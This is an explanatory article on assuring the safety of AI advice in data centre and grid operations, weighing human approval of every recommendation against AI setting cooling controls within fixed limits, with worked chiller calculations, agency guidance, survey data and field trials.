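# Safety assurance for AI advice in data centre and critical infrastructure operations

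## What an AI adviser does in a data centre plant, and what can go wrong

A data centre is a building full of computers that need continuous power and cooling. Operators of data centres, power grids and other critical plant now use AI systems to recommend cooling settings, diagnose alarms, predict equipment faults and draft switching procedures. An AI adviser is a system that recommends actions on physical plant but cannot carry them out. A person decides whether to follow the recommendation and takes any action. Safety assurance means establishing, before anyone acts, that following the advice will not interrupt the service, damage equipment or injure someone.

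Engineers disagree about how much of the decision must stay with a person. Some hold that a qualified person, meaning someone with demonstrated training and skill on the equipment and its hazards, must make every decision. Others would let AI adjust some controls itself within fixed limits on their settings. Conventional controls enforce these limits, and the AI cannot change them. Much of the argument depends on how the plant behaves when something breaks.

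### Cooling, power and spare capacity

All the electricity that servers draw ends up as heat (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations*). A hall whose servers draw 1 MW therefore needs at least 1 MW of cooling. In a typical chilled-water plant, the heat leaves through three loops, one of air and two of water. Fans blow cool air through the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) and draw the warm air back across a coil filled with cold water. Pumps move that water to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, which transfers the heat to the second water loop. That loop runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat away.

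The densest racks need liquid closer to the chips. Van Geet and Sickinger (2024), in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, describe cooling distribution units that pump liquid through cold plates on the processors, in racks that now exceed 125 kW. Some sites also store chilled water or ice. A tank of chilled water can discharge almost at once, but ice takes 12 to 15 minutes to bring the water down to temperature. Talib (2026), in *Rethinking thermal storage as a capacity tool*, therefore rules out ice as the only backup.

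Electricity arrives from the utility, passes through switchgear and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and reaches the racks through power distribution units. If the utility feed fails, the UPS powers the servers while a generator starts and a transfer switch connects the building to it. According to the trade publication ACHR News, a battery UPS lasts 15 minutes or more and a flywheel UPS lasts up to a few minutes.

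Fans, pumps and chillers typically have no uninterruptible power supply, according to *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. The servers keep producing heat, and without any cooling the air can warm by 5°C a minute or more. In the paper's simulation of a 400 kW hall, the generator started after one minute and the chiller after twelve, and the room stayed too hot until about 17 minutes after the power failed. The paper is based on work from 2011, and racks have become denser since.

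Operators guard against breakdowns with spare units. If N units can carry the full load, an N+1 plant has one more, so any single unit can fail or be taken out for maintenance without loss of service. Running the spare uses extra energy. Van Geet and Sickinger describe two UPS units in an N+1 arrangement, each running at only 30% of its capacity, a level at which UPS units waste a larger share of the power passing through them. Software that minimises energy use will therefore tend to choose settings that reduce spare capacity.

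An example hall has 1 MW of IT load, spread over 100 racks of 10 kW each, and three chillers that can each remove 500 kW of heat. Racks with this load are ordinary. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average typical rack drew just over 11 kW. Two chillers match the IT load and the third is the spare, so the plant is nominally N+1. One mild night, the adviser recommends switching off chiller 3 to save energy.

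### From the sensor to the stop button

That recommendation was based on readings from sensors for water temperature, water flow and the air in the hall. Sensors drift. Drift is a gradual change in a sensor, a plant or its data that makes a model less accurate. Sensors can also be in the wrong place. Van Geet and Sickinger say thermometers should go in front of the racks, where the servers take in air, and not on a wall behind them.

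The readings go into a data store called a historian. A value can arrive late, carry the wrong label or freeze at its last good figure. Donnellan and colleagues found that, on average, more than 90% of the operators they surveyed were very or mostly confident in their operational data, but the survey did not check the data.

Next, a model turns the readings into advice. The model may be out of date because the plant has changed, or current conditions may fall outside its training data. It may also lack an important fact, such as that a contractor has drained a cooling tower. *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports that CME's markets stopped for more than ten hours in November 2025 after staff at an Illinois data centre did not follow the procedure for draining cooling towers and the cooling system overloaded.

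The advice then appears on a screen. An instruction to stop chiller 3 with no explanation gives the technician little to check, and false alarms on the same screen compete for attention. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies in six other countries, describes both problems, as well as overreliance on AI. The technician may accept the output without checking it adequately (automation bias) or, after years of good advice, may have lost the skill to run the plant without it. CISA suggests training staff to compare the output with other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear.

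In the last step, someone presses stop. The command can go to the wrong machine, a valve can stick, or conditions in the hall may have changed since the model's last reading. An attacker who can alter the data or the model can cause many of the same errors.

### Four kinds of adviser

The model in the middle of that chain can be one of several different types. A predictive machine-learning model learns patterns from past data and outputs a forecast, for example that a generator will probably fail within 30 days. Someone else has to work out what to do about it. According to Wang and colleagues, the main weakness of this type is that a plant in stable operation generates few records of rare or abnormal states, and the model may produce physically implausible results for conditions its data doesn't cover.

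An optimiser searches possible settings for the combination with the best score, which usually means low energy use with temperatures inside bounds. It often recommends a setpoint, the target value a controller tries to hold, such as a supply-air temperature. It uses a predictive model to estimate the effect of each setting, so errors in that model affect its recommendations. The recommendations also depend on what its engineers include in the score. If the score gives no value to spare capacity, switching off chiller 3 carries no penalty for the capacity lost.

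Switching off redundant equipment may not save much power. A pump's power draw rises with the cube of its speed, so in the ideal case three pumps at two-thirds speed move as much water as two at full speed for less than half the power. Van Geet and Sickinger therefore recommend running redundant pumps slowly. Whether the same holds for chillers depends on their efficiency at part load.

A physics-based model uses equations for heat, flow or electricity, with parameters fitted to the site. A digital twin is a model of a particular facility, updated with live data. Such simulations can estimate what would happen if a chiller failed at full load, even if that has never happened. According to Wang and colleagues, their usual defects are unmeasured parameters and terms missing from the equations, such as heat coming in through the walls.

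A language model generates text from patterns it learned from other text. It can summarise a manual, suggest causes for an alarm or draft a procedure. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and CISA warns that it can make up plausible but false answers. Products combine all of these tools. For example, an optimiser may run on a digital twin and pass its result to a language model, which writes the explanation shown on the screen. Either the calculation or the explanation can then fail without the other.

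### How much authority, and at which level

*Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) notes that some platforms can both recommend changes and make them. When the AI only advises, a person carries out every change. With automatic control within limits, the AI moves a setpoint inside a range that it cannot widen. With automatic reconfiguration, it changes how mechanical or electrical equipment is arranged, though Smolaks knew of no product that did this fully automatically. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 31% of operators would let AI choose setpoints within ranges, and 16% would let it make configuration changes.

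Chiller 3 is hard to place in these categories because "off" on a screen can mean either that a chiller is on standby, ready to start by itself, or that someone has isolated it at its breaker. Standby is part of routine control, since conventional controllers start and stop chillers all the time as the load varies. Isolating a chiller at its breaker is a reconfiguration of the plant.

If the AI does more than advise, the plant needs a fallback control, meaning the conventional or manual control the plant returns to when the AI fails or someone switches it off. Vigilent, a vendor that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its fail-safes ensure full cooling if the AI controls have a problem.

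Engineers use the Purdue model to describe where such software sits. The model ranks the computers at an industrial site by their distance from the physical process. Levels 0 to 3 are broadly operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The table applies CISA's version of the model to the example hall.

| Purdue level | In the example hall | Typical place for AI |
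|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature and flow sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller on each chiller | Small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and alarms for the cooling plant | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian and site-wide monitoring | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
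| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, documents, company-wide analysis | Language models and AI agents, often on exported data |

The adviser that recommends stopping chiller 3 would normally run at level 3. If the operator later lets it write setpoints directly, its output, including any errors, goes to the controllers at level 1 without a person having to check it first.

### Why a good average is not enough

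Functional safety, service reliability and cybersecurity are easy to confuse. In CISA's usage, functional safety is physical safety, meaning the plant does not harm people or property. Service reliability is whether the computers keep running, which operators measure as uptime. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If a hall overheats and its servers shut down, that is a reliability failure, and if the heat damages equipment, it is also a safety failure. A wrong switching step that energises a cable while someone is working on it is a functional safety failure, even if every server stays up. If an intruder plants false temperature readings, that is a security failure, which can lead to a reliability or safety failure.

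Published results for AI in cooling mostly concern a fourth property, energy. Wang and colleagues cite a learned controller that, in simulation, used 26.9% less cooling energy than conventional feedback control. Such evidence typically comes from simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 control studies, of which 18 had tested their method only in simulation and 5 had tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. The counts are rough because one person classified the studies from their abstracts, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

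Even a well-measured average from a real hall would not show whether the advice is safe. An adviser that issues one recommendation an hour and is right 99.9% of the time is still wrong about nine times a year, and all nine errors could fall on the hottest afternoons, when the plant has the least spare capacity. A hall can also have an acceptable mean temperature while one rack overheats. The savings record is almost useless for judging advice about spare equipment, because the savings are the same whether or not chiller 3 would start, until another chiller trips and chiller 3 is needed.

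### The assurance case for chiller 3

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the example, the claim could be that staff may follow a recommendation to put chiller 3 on standby whenever the IT load is below 800 kW, without any server taking in air above 27°C (roughly the recommended maximum for most equipment), even if a running chiller trips.

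The argument divides that claim into three parts that someone can check: two chillers can remove all the heat at that load, conventional controls start chiller 3 without the AI if one of them trips, and chiller 3 reaches useful output before the air gets too warm. The evidence would include calibrated meter readings for the heat load, and a test in which staff tripped a chiller under load and timed the replacement. A year of energy savings would not support any of the three parts. A trial in shadow mode, where the AI produces recommendations on live data and nobody acts on them, would show how often it recommends standby when the load is too high.

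The hall's heat includes more than the IT load, because electrical equipment also loses power as heat. With a UPS that is 95% efficient, 1,000 kW of computing draws about 1,053 kW, and if the UPS room shares the chilled water, the plant has to remove all of it. Fans and lights add more heat. Two chillers remove 1,000 kW, so at the full 1 MW IT load the recommendation is wrong even if every machine is working properly. It could work on a mild night only if the cooling tower removed some of the heat directly, without the chillers, which some plants can do.

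Two chillers can cope up to an IT load of 950 kW, and one alone up to 475 kW. Between those figures, if a running chiller trips, everything depends on how quickly chiller 3 starts. Suppose the servers draw 800 kW. The heat comes to about 840 kW, a trip leaves one chiller removing 500, and the remaining 340 kW goes into the water, the air and the building. If the loop holds 10 cubic metres of water and (as a simplification) the water absorbs all of it, the temperature rises by about half a degree a minute:

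$$\frac{340\ \text{kW}}{10{,}000\ \text{kg}\times 4.19\ \text{kJ/(kg}\,{}^\circ\text{C)}}\approx 0.008\ {}^\circ\text{C/s}\approx 0.5\ {}^\circ\text{C/min}$$

At that rate, the water warms by 6°C over the 12-minute restart that Lin and colleagues assumed. If the air warms in step with the water, a hall with a supply-air setpoint of 20°C stays just under 27°C. A hall with a setpoint of 24°C, perhaps raised on the advice of the same optimiser, passes 27°C after about six minutes. Trane (2024), a manufacturer, claims that its fast-restart chiller reaches 80% load in about three minutes, which would be soon enough for both halls. But that figure is for a chiller that was running until it lost power, and chiller 3 may have been idle for weeks. Denser halls have even less time. Cundall, an engineering consultancy, says in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that the water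 temperature there rises in a matter of seconds.

So chiller 3 must be on standby and not isolated, with power, a working pump and a cooling tower available, and somebody must have started it recently enough to trust it. Nobody should be about to take chiller 1 or 2 out for maintenance. The load must not rise by more than 150 kW from its current 800 kW, or two chillers will no longer be able to cool the hall, and Talib notes that clusters training AI models can make cooling demand fluctuate rapidly. The servers must also really be drawing 800 kW, because a power meter that reads 20% low would show that figure when the hall was running at its full 1 MW.

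## The case for leaving every decision to a qualified person

If the hall's power reading is 20% low, the AI adviser has only that faulty reading to work from. A technician could discover the error with a clamp meter, and even without one might doubt the reading, knowing that the servers drew 1 MW last week and that nobody has switched any off since.

Engineers who want a qualified person to make every decision accept that AI can monitor thousands of readings at once, rank alarms and propose actions. But they want someone who understands the equipment to judge each proposal and be free to refuse it.

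### Responsibility, site knowledge and time

Part of the case is that people can be held responsible for their decisions. CISA and its partner agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." If a technician isolates the wrong machine and a colleague gets hurt, an inspector can ask what the technician checked, and the employer can withdraw permission to work on the equipment. Nobody can hold a model to account in this way. Smolaks lists lack of accountability for outcomes among operators' common objections to AI, along with loss of control and difficulty seeing how the software reached a decision.

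But a person can be responsible for a decision that a machine makes. A protection relay trips a breaker without human approval, and the engineer who set the relay is responsible for the result. The agencies also note that people build tools to carry out safety practices, and that AI tools are no different. The responsible person must still be able to understand and control whatever makes the decision, which is much easier with a relay than with a model trained on years of plant data.

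A more practical argument is that the technician may know things about the site that are missing from the adviser's data, such as that chiller 2 has sounded rough since Tuesday, that a contractor is working on a cooling tower, or that a customer plans to start a large computing job at midnight. Somebody could enter all of this, but on a busy site somebody will forget. CISA also warns that rare, safety-related situations are hard to capture in training data, and that doing so takes the expertise of the people who run the plant. Site knowledge does not guarantee a correct decision, however. In the CME outage, the staff knew they were draining cooling towers and still got the procedure wrong.

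The third argument is that advice leaves time to stop a mistake. A wrong recommendation does no damage until somebody follows it, but CISA cautions that when AI acts directly on controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. In the example hall, a technician can spend ten minutes checking the advice to stop chiller 3 while all three chillers keep running, losing only ten minutes of energy savings. If software had already stopped the chiller and another one then tripped, the hall with the 24°C setpoint would pass 27°C in about six minutes.

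Leaving every decision to a qualified person works for changes to a plant that is working normally. After a failure, waiting for a person is dangerous, so conventional controls start the spare chiller automatically. The requirement for a human decision applies to the AI's proposals and leaves that older automation in place.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies is the closest thing to an official statement of this view, though it takes a milder position.

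The agencies first ask owners to consider whether an established technology already meets the need. For chiller 3, one may well do so, because an ordinary controller needs only one comparison to apply a rule that puts the chiller on standby whenever the load is below 800 kW. An AI adviser then has to offer something the rule can't, such as a forecast that the load will rise within the hour, and the improvement has to justify the extra complexity.

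CISA illustrates how an owner might weigh this up with a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures. The system must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and rarely raise false alarms. The only risk in the assessment is that staff might replace equipment too early. An operator who copied the example would need to add the risk that the AI misses a failure, which is the more serious error for a backup generator.

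The agencies recommend limiting, but not banning, direct control by AI without a human in the loop, so their guidance does not demand human approval of every action. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, separate sensors or particular changes of state to signal when a person should step in. They also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback control, and they want owners to set in advance the performance level at which the plant returns to it.

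CISA suggests handling advice more simply, by passing it through the site's existing change-management process. Typically, one person writes up the proposed change, including steps for undoing it, and a second person reviews it. For chiller 3, the request would list the conditions for safe standby, such as the maximum load. The technician would then have several specific things to check, whereas the screen only let them accept or reject the advice.

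The agencies also want operators to know how often the system raises false alarms, how often it misses a real problem, and the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Suppose a fault predictor monitors 200 machines, two of which will fail in the next 30 days. It catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy machines. In a month it flags about ten healthy machines and, on average, 1.8 failing ones, so roughly five alarms in six are false, even though a vendor could truthfully describe the product as 95% accurate. It also misses a failure about once every five months.

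Logs let operators work out such rates and find out what went wrong. CISA recommends recording the system's inputs and outputs with their times, and giving the AI its own identity in the log, separate from staff and other machines. If the example hall overheated, investigators could see that the adviser had been given a load figure of 800 kW when the true load was 1 MW. They could also see whether a person or the software had stopped chiller 3.

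The agencies also recommend that the plant's network push data out to the AI, with no standing connection from the AI back in. They propose this mainly to keep attackers out, but it also helps limit the AI to giving advice. Software with no route to the controllers can't move a valve, even if somebody misconfigures it, though it can still give bad advice.

CISA recommends written procedures and training in what to do when the AI's output is invalid, so that operators keep their manual skills. It also lists practice for emergencies as a benefit of keeping people involved in decisions. Operators get that practice if they calculate the heat load before accepting a recommendation, but not if they just click "accept" forty times a shift. The agencies give no measurements for the benefits they list, and experiments would be needed to show whether such checks catch errors.

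They also advise buyers to ask vendors for notice when a product gives improper advice, and for the ability to switch AI features off. They are firmest about language models, which they think should almost certainly not make safety decisions. All of the guidance is voluntary.

### The operator's authority on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electricity grid and certifies control-room operators. In November 2024 it published a white paper that gives the operator the final input when AI supports real-time operations. The AI's output adds to the alarms, displays, written procedures and personal experience that an operator already uses.

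ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes the same division of work in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It says machine learning provides recommendations in real time, which operators use to make faster and better-informed decisions.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI advice, but it can leave less time for careful review. If a tool shortens a decision from five minutes to thirty seconds, some of the time may be saved because the tool calculates faster, and some because the operator no longer works through the calculations. The operator's final authority protects the grid only if they have enough time and information to disagree with the tool.

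### What data centre operators would allow

Data centres have no equivalent of NERC's certified operators, but there is survey evidence on what their managers would accept. Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and studies data centres, asks in its annual survey for which tasks respondents would "allow AI to make operational decisions in a data center". The question assumes that the AI "has been adequately trained with historical data", and respondents choose all the answers that apply. Donnellan and colleagues report these results:

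| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing documents such as operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Most respondents would let AI interpret the plant's data, but most would not let it control the equipment. That fits the case for human decisions, but the survey measured opinion, not safety. It also didn't specify the type of AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of a cooling optimiser or a chatbot. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers, and expect the results to change as operators gain experience with specialist tools.

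The question's wording also assumes adequate training, which is one of the things in dispute. It is about AI making decisions, so the answers can't show how many respondents would accept AI advice if a technician made the final decision. A person who holds the strict view could consistently answer "none" and still use an AI adviser every day.

Most of the changes between the two years are too small to interpret. The figure for equipment control fell by four percentage points, but chance alone could shift it by about five, even if both surveys were random samples. The high figure for alarm analysis is not very reassuring, because software that ranks alarms determines which ones a technician looks at first. If it puts an important alarm at the bottom of the list, a qualified person may never make a decision about it.

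Operators who have used these products would provide better evidence, but Donnellan and colleagues say that few have experience with AI built for data centres, and that those who do are reluctant to share results that could help competitors.

### A fixed line for generative AI

Some engineers would go further than the joint guidance and prohibit certain uses, however well the AI performs. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a working group of control-system suppliers, makes such a proposal. The group included staff of ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. The International Society of Automation, a professional body, hosted the group to support research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, but the briefing isn't an official position of the society.

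The group draws what it calls a "bright line" around systems whose failure would have extreme consequences, such as the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. Generative AI, which includes language models, may guide the operator of such a system but may never act on it alone. A person, whom the group calls the command broker, must choose the action.

The argument for leaving every decision to a qualified person depends on determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test how it will behave. In the 1990s, American nuclear plants ran some safety functions on circuit boards whose logic engineers tested rigorously. By the early 2010s, plants had replaced the boards with small computers running more than 20,000 lines of code. According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, some engineers consider that the upper limit for formal methods,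 which use mathematics to prove that a program does what its specification requires. For certain extremely high-impact systems, engineers wrapped the complicated device in a simpler one that they could test completely. Generative models are far too complex for formal methods, and their answers can vary from one run to the next.

The group treats other machine learning very differently:

| Consequences if the controlled system fails | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
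|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Guides the operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Moderate | Suggests actions to the operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Low | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

So the proposal restricts language models more than the joint guidance does, but it is looser about almost everything else. An ordinary optimiser could stop chiller 3 without anyone's approval. An engineer who wants a person to make every decision can agree with the first two rows of the middle column, but has to reject the entire right-hand column. The group isn't entirely consistent, because elsewhere in the briefing it says that regulators should restrict AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand on the grid, with no exception for conventional machine learning.

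The distinction also relies heavily on repeatability, but a deterministic model with a faulty sensor will give the same wrong answer every time. If a model keeps learning after testing, the version in use is no longer the one that passed. Products that combine several tools are even harder to classify. If an optimiser chooses an action and a language model only explains it, the right-hand column might apply, but if the language model can alter the command, the middle column should apply.

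*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* illustrates the problem with a fictional grid operator named Jim, who decides how much power an electric vehicle charging station may draw. His AI assistant recommends a limit based on a forecast from a support vector machine, a conventional type of machine learning. The forecast is wrong, the chargers overload the local power line, and the area loses supply. Jim was doing the job of a command broker when he approved the bad advice. The story's remedy is to connect his software to live grid data and add automatic checks. The case therefore supports independent checks more than it supports human approval or a ban on generative AI.

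A practical advantage of a fixed line is that an auditor can check whether a site obeys it without first settling how good the AI is. It also guards against operators gradually handing over control. The group describes a speculative future in which grid operators find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and eventually let them control circuit breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. A prohibition would block that last step, but by then the operators would already depend on the tools, and their approval might be a weak safeguard.

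### The cost of checking every recommendation

The obvious objection to having a person check every recommendation is the expense. If an AI adviser makes one recommendation an hour and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the checks take up six hours of a technician's time every day. Suppose that stopping chiller 3 saves 20 kW for eight hours. That is 160 kWh, worth $16 at 10 cents per kWh. If the technician costs the employer $60 an hour, the check costs $15, which leaves a saving of $1.

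Checking also limits how often the plant can adjust. Automatic controls can follow the weather and the load minute by minute, but no technician will approve a new setpoint every five minutes all night. Smolaks accepts that advisory systems can't match the efficiency gains of full automation. Qualified people are also hard to find. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs, up from 46% a year earlier, and 38% reported a shortage of electrical skills.

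The usual answer is that outages cost far more than technicians. Of the 77 operators who told Donnellan and colleagues what a significant outage in the past three years had cost, 71% put it at $100,000 or more. At $15 a check, $100,000 pays for about 6,700 checks, or roughly nine months of hourly advice, so review pays for itself if it prevents one such outage every nine months. That is a demanding target, because if the adviser makes about nine errors a year, most may be harmless, and the technician would have to catch the ones that matter. People also cause failures. Of the operators who had an outage, 89% believed that better management, processes or configuration could have avoided it.

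Having staff review every recommendation is more practical if they concentrate on the few that reduce spare capacity and spend only a moment on a half-degree setpoint change. They can also review a type of change once and approve it for repeated use under stated conditions. But the more they rely on these standing approvals, the closer they come to letting the software decide within limits.

When the AI only advises and a qualified person decides, the operator gets evidence that is hard to get any other way. Smolaks says that this arrangement builds operators' confidence in the software's decisions. But confidence can grow for poor reasons, such as a year that happened to pass without a chiller trip, so a record of the advice and its results matters more. If technicians log each recommendation, what they did about it, their reasons and what happened next, a year of hourly advice gives 8,760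 entries from the actual plant. The operator can look up how the adviser performed on hot afternoons, during maintenance and with a failed sensor, and can see which of these conditions are missing from the log.

The log will always be least informative about the advice that technicians refused, because nobody finds out what would have happened if they had followed it. If they rejected forty recommendations to put chiller 3 on standby, some may have been safe. To find out, an operator could deliberately accept a few such recommendations on mild nights, with a technician beside the chiller ready to restart it.

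## The case for letting AI set cooling controls within fixed limits

Suppose the technicians at the example hall log a year of hourly advice and find that they accepted almost every half-degree setpoint change. Some engineers would then let the software choose cooling setpoints itself, within fixed limits, but would not let it isolate chiller 3 or control the power supply.

### What supporters of automatic control argue

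Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), a blog post by a company that sells such software, makes this case through the diary of a fictional data centre operator. The operator's firm starts the AI on much tighter temperature limits than it has promised its customers, and loosens them after some months of stable running. The plant's existing control logic stays in place and checks every setpoint. If the connection drops, or someone makes a manual change outside the limits, the AI switches itself off and the old logic takes over without a jump in the settings. The energy savings reported in the diary are also fictional.

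The diary contrasts this plant with one where staff start every chiller by hand, even in the middle of the night, and sometimes make mistakes. Software that chooses setpoints every five minutes makes 288 choices a day and uses the same method at 3 am as at noon. A busy technician may apply a recommendation an hour late or skip it, whereas automatic control carries out the action that engineers tested.

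Supporters also point out that cooling systems change slowly, which leaves time to correct a poor setting. However, the heat they remove can change much faster. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that AI computing can go from idle to full heat output in milliseconds, while chillers and pumps take minutes to hours to respond.

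In the example hall, the difference is manageable. If the load jumps from 800 kW to 1 MW with chiller 3 on standby, the two running chillers fall about 53 kW short, and the 10 cubic metres of water in the loop warm by only 0.4°C in five minutes. But a 50 kW rack has far less air and liquid around it per kilowatt of heat, and it can overheat well before the next five-minute decision. Faster conventional controllers therefore have to hold the targets that the AI can choose.

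### How fixed limits work

One such limit follows from the earlier estimate that, at an IT load of 800 kW, the example hall warms by about 6°C while chiller 3 starts after a trip. To keep the air entering the servers below 27°C, the supply-air setpoint should be no higher than 21°C. With a lower limit of 18°C, the controller applies this rule:

$$T_{\text{applied}}=\min\bigl(21\,^\circ\text{C},\ \max(18\,^\circ\text{C},\ T_{\text{requested}})\bigr)$$

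If the controller's upper limit is 21°C, it reduces a request from the AI for 24°C to 21°C and passes a request for 19.5°C through unchanged. The controller could also cap each change at half a degree, keep all three chillers running above 800 kW, and return to a standard setpoint if no new command arrives for ten minutes. These safeguards work regardless of the quality of the AI's predictions, provided the AI has no access to the controller's program.

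Such rules limit only what the AI can request. If a valve sticks, the air can get warmer than 21°C even though the controller never allows a setpoint above that. The hall therefore also needs a conventional override that forces full cooling when the measured air temperature gets too high.

The limits are hard to write. Engineers from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the manufacturer Trane found this when they put learned control into two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write rules precise enough for software. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out which rules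 were necessary.

They could at least see that problem. A missing rule is harder to notice, and an optimiser is likely to find settings the rule would have prohibited. Phaidra says that the most efficient settings typically lie at the edges of the permitted range. The example hall could therefore spend most of the year at 21°C, so engineers should choose a limit they would accept as a permanent setting.

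### How Google moved from advice to control

Google began with prediction, publishing a white paper in 2014 on neural networks that estimated power usage effectiveness (a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses). Ullah and colleagues write that early models of this kind, trained on a plant's own sensor data, were accurate enough to guide the choice of setpoints. They add that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy with the energy it saves.

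In 2016 Google and DeepMind began using AI predictions to recommend cooling settings, and data centre operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains why this changed in 2018. The operators said that the system had taught them some good practices but took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work, but did not claim that automatic control would be safer.

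One of the practices they learned was to spread the cooling over more machines, the opposite of the advice to stop chiller 3. The best choice depends on the plant and its load. Luo and colleagues found that at one of the commercial sites, two chillers used more power than one when the load was about 700 kW, but less when it was about 2,800 kW.

In the 2018 system, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints. The software ran in Google's cloud and sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked the settings again before applying them.

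DeepMind says it built in eight safety mechanisms. One is an uncertainty estimate, which removes actions whose effects the AI can't predict with confidence. Luo and colleagues, who used a similar algorithm in the commercial buildings, give the details. They trained several neural networks on the same data, each with a different random start, and treated disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. At each step the software generated about 100,000 candidate actions that obeyed the limits on settings. It then kept a candidate only if

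$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a sensor reading, σ is the spread of their predictions, u is the limit on that reading, and α sets how cautious the software is. Suppose the limit is 27°C, α is 2 and the average prediction is 25.8°C. With a spread of 0.4°C, the cautious estimate is 26.6°C and the candidate survives. With a spread of 0.8°C, it is 27.4°C and the software discards the candidate. From those that remain, it usually picks the one with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use, and occasionally tries a more uncertain one to learn from the result.

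This filter catches uncertainty only when the networks' predictions differ, and networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. For example, the old controllers in the commercial buildings had kept many settings constant, and the networks often learned to predict energy use from the weather and load alone. Their predictions matched the records well but were useless for choosing a setting. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew about chillers.

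Neither safety check depends on the neural networks. Google's software compared each action with a list of constraints from the operators, and the local control system then compared it with its own list. If a software error in the cloud corrupts a command after the first check, the local system can still reject it. But if both lists contain the same wrong limit, neither check will catch an action that the limit wrongly allows.

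Operators could switch out of AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its on-site rules. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the plant could use, giving up some savings for safety. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30% after a few months, but described no controlled trial and did not say how often temperatures exceeded their limits.

Google also tried a simpler form of learned control on its server floors, where fans and water valves regulate the air. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the controller made small random changes within safe bounds, fitted a linear model to the results, and used the model to plan its next actions. It worked safely in a large commercial system. So learned control doesn't require deep neural networks, which are much harder for an engineer to inspect than a linear model.

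### Trials in working buildings

Luo and colleagues directly compared conventional control with their own software, which used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the best score over time. The two sites were a university chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The engineers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

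The AI cut energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. It saved most in cool weather at low load and least on hot days at high load, probably because there are few ways to adjust a plant running near full capacity. The average savings therefore come mainly from the easier hours. The AI sometimes broke the limits on sensor readings, about as often as the conventional controller did, and some of those limits were too tight for either to meet. A data centre might not accept the same rate of violations, because an overheated server is more serious than a slightly warm office.

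In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report running a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms at a working data centre in China. They trained it only on past records so that it would not have to learn by making mistakes on live equipment. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. The data centre's operator let it run four units in a room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. During the early tests, most of the units stayed under conventional control and could have made up for a mistake.

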